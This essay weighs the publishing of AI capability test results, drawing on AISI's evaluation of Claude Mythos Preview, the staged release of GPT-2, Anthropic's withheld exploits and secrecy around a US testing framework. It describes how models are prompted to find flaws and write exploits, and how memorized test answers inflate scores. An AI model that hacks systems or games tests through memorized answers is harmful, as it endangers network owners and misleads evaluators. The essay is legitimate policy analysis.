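The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over a simulated corporate network from start to finish, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. It also states that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network. Readers who saw only the headline result might have assumed it could. Publishing this limitation gave criminals almost no help, because they already prefer badly defended networks.

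AISI also published the number of attempts, which readers need to judge how uncertain a comparison between models is. Kumail Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts and that a newer version succeeded in 6 out of 10 a month later. Chance alone could produce that difference. If two models both succeed 45% of the time, their results in ten attempts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

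Checkers need to know the methods because a test that doesn't push a model hard enough makes it look safer than it is. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. Someone with more money could presumably get better results from it.

How much the methods help someone who wants to misuse a model depends on whether they can access it. In April 2026 only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so advice on getting exploits out of it was of little use to a criminal until a comparable model became available. If the model were open-weight, the same advice would work immediately on every copy, and the developer could not stop people from using it.

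### Hiding questions to protect the test, or to protect people

Testers hide some questions, even harmless ones, because a model that has seen the answers during training may remember them. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's 100 questions, and 30 typical questions leak with their answers. If it memorizes those answers, it gets all 30 right, along with 35 of the other 70. Its score rises from 50 to 65, although it is no more capable.

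Other questions are hazardous in themselves, and testers would hide them even if nobody ever used the test again.

If testers keep questions secret only to protect the test, they can publish a few samples, show the rest to an outside checker, and release old questions once they have written new ones. They can also detect cheating by comparing a model's scores on the published and secret questions. But if a question is itself dangerous, replacing it doesn't make it safe to release.

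In tests of hacking ability, the two reasons often overlap. Mythos Preview had become too good for Anthropic's older tests, and Carlini and colleagues worried that a model might reproduce solutions to known flaws from its training data, so they had it search for flaws that nobody had found yet. Such flaws make a good test because no one has written about them, which is also why publishing them is dangerous. Publishing a flaw does little harm once the vendor has patched it and users have installed the patch, but by then the flaw is also much less useful as a test, since the next model's training data may include a description of it.

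Dangerous biological knowledge does not expire like this. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so designers of biology tests may leave out hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one AI model performed on many tests, used the Virology Capabilities Test. That test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material.

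The omission makes the test safer to share but less informative about what people fear most. A model that scores well can help with the practical problems that virologists face. It might do better or worse on the missing material, and a good score does not show that it could guide an amateur through making a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

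It also skipped 172 of the test's 279 questions, but only because they require images, and it warns readers not to treat the result on the other 107 as a score for the whole test. Testers should always explain such gaps. If they publish only a "virology score", readers can't tell whether questions were left out for safety, to keep the test valid or for technical reasons.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made an early and much-criticised attempt to separate these levels. It announced GPT-2 with a research paper, test results and samples of the model's writing, including a fluent news story about unicorns, but released only a small version of the model. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time, ending with the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

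OpenAI had published some of GPT-2's outputs, including a fake story about unicorns, because they were harmless in themselves. The company feared mass production of such text, so it considered the model dangerous to release. But a single output can be dangerous if it is an exploit or a set of laboratory instructions.

Others soon gained the same ability despite the delay. In August 2019 the two students who replicated GPT-2 released their own version of the largest model, drawing on what OpenAI had published and on other researchers' code. The announcement itself may have encouraged them by showing that such a model was possible and how large it had to be.

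The lack of visible misuse doesn't show who was right about GPT-2. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the model was never much use to propagandists. OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, because convincing fake reviews are hard to spot.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It published extensive test results and gave the model only to selected organisations. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

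Carlini and colleagues were open about their methods, which were simple. They put a program in an isolated environment and gave the model a short request to look for a flaw. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Hiding the methods would have achieved little, because anyone who had the model could easily have thought of them.

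They withheld nearly all the full outputs because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. They described some of the flaws only in general terms, and in one case did not name the program. This was sensible, because in Madhavapeddy's experience attackers with AI agents can find a flaw from a rumour.

It also made some of Anthropic's claims hard to verify, as Carlini and colleagues admitted. To partly remedy this, they published hashes of documents describing various flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the codes match, the company already had that exact document in April.

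This prevents Anthropic from quietly improving its evidence later. A match doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, though, and readers have to trust the company until it releases the documents. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, but it has since let its normal deadline pass for some serious flaws, so some documents may be late too.

Contractors hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. The company used this to estimate that the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. The estimate is reasonable if the 198 reports were typical, but outsiders could not check whether they were.

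AISI's results were more independent. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI ran its own tests and did not audit Anthropic's, so it confirmed that the model was unusually capable but not that the company had found thousands of serious flaws.

The test results did affect the release. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for restricting access. But Anthropic knew about this skill before it published anything, so publication can't have caused the decision. In Arora's data, by contrast, most vendors learned of a flaw on the day it became public.

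Restricting access could only delay the spread of these capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to give only to a small group of companies. This resembles the rediscovery of a software flaw, and it supports Anthropic's decision to warn people early. But we can't use the software studies to predict how long such a lead will last, because a second developer needs money, computers and skilled staff, while someone may be able to rediscover a flaw in a free weekend.

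### The US government's secret framework

The US government became more secretive after Mythos Preview. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

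The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before selected partners got them.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model on them, even by accident, and some of the tasks might involve usable exploits. The framework is different because it is supposed to cover things like confidentiality rules and the choice of partners, which are unlikely to help anyone learn to hack.

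Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

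Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that officials are now choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

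The White House withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them from the government's letter of 30 October. They are the seven-page framework itself, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. In the letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security" and also cited business confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

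Withholding the partners' names is easy to defend, because thieves could use them to learn who has a copy of an unreleased model. The government might also worry that developers would build models just below a published threshold for review. That worry could justify blacking out a few lines of the framework, but the government said it could not release any part of any record.

In August, a group of Democratic senators had suggested a better division between what to publish and what to classify. They wanted a public framework and an unclassified answer to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

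Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. People in the industry told Semafor that AI companies the government had not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders also don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI might have to wait until an American model is public before testing it.

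Unpublished results can still change what companies release, as Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 did. But only outsiders who had read the report, such as Katie Moussouris, could judge whether the export controls were a good decision.

### Outside checks and early warnings

Some published results are useful in much the way Littlefield wanted software warnings to be. CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a business that read about them could choose another model. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the Republican senator Ted Budd gave this example and asked the White House to let the centre publish again. He added that other researchers build on CAISI's findings.

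As with jailbreaks, though, switching products is no protection against somebody else's misuse of a model.

Publication also makes it harder for officials to tone down a result. ABC News reports that staff at the US centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear officials will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Supporters think the arrangement may bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side can cite a changed result, but the public couldn't notice one if the centre published nothing.

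Early warning is probably the best reason to publish headline results, and people can act on them without seeing an exploit. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A bank planning a year ahead would expect these abilities to grow almost threefold at the old rate and almost sixfold at the new one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster rate predicted, although AISI could not say whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

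Senior financial officials did react to Mythos Preview. Mosk recounts that within about a week of the announcement, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. The governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." Private briefings may have mattered as much as the published results, and warnings from central bankers don't by themselves make computers safer.

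AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of this kind to the public, with safeguards. At the patching pace Cyentia measured, a typical firm could have fixed more than half of its vulnerable machines in that time, but not all. However, nearly all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found had no update available in April.

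Mosk's comparison suggests that publishing a model's results prompts less preparation than giving firms access to the model. The Chinese firms could also read the published results, but without the model their disclosures did not surge. The evidence is weak, because disclosing flaws is only one way of preparing.

### Pointing misusers to what works

People who want to withhold results worry that misusers will learn from them where to put their effort. A criminal who reads that amateurs used a model to get working exploits overnight learns that it is worth obtaining that kind of model or trying the nearest public one. The GPT-2 replication shows that capable people do follow up such announcements, though the two students who carried it out meant no harm.

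The software evidence applies directly to the full outputs of hacking tests, because these outputs are flaws and exploits. Publishing an exploit before a patch is available probably leads to earlier attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Anthropic was therefore right to treat the flaws like any others and report them to vendors first.

The evidence applies to headline results only by analogy. Attacks surge after somebody publishes a flaw because attackers then know which program to attack and where. "This model is good at hacking" is a much vaguer clue, and attackers can't use the model itself to follow it up while access is restricted. We also can't infer from the studies of attack traffic how many people will try something because they have read that it is possible.

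The analogy is weakest in biology. Researchers could measure the effect of publishing security flaws because attackers tried to break into computers millions of times and most attempts did limited damage. Biological attacks are very rare, and a single one could kill a great many people, so nobody can or should wait for similar statistics. Swire's comparison of what attackers and defenders gain is more useful here. A model's full answers on how to work with a dangerous pathogen could greatly help an attacker, while most defenders need to know only how well the model did and what kind of task it was given.

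Publicity may also affect AI developers differently from software vendors. A published flaw embarrasses a vendor, but a frightening capability result can help a developer sell its model, because security teams want one that finds thousands of flaws. Developers therefore have some reason to exaggerate. The outputs that would prove their claims are often too dangerous to publish, so an independent tester may be the only outsider able to check those claims.
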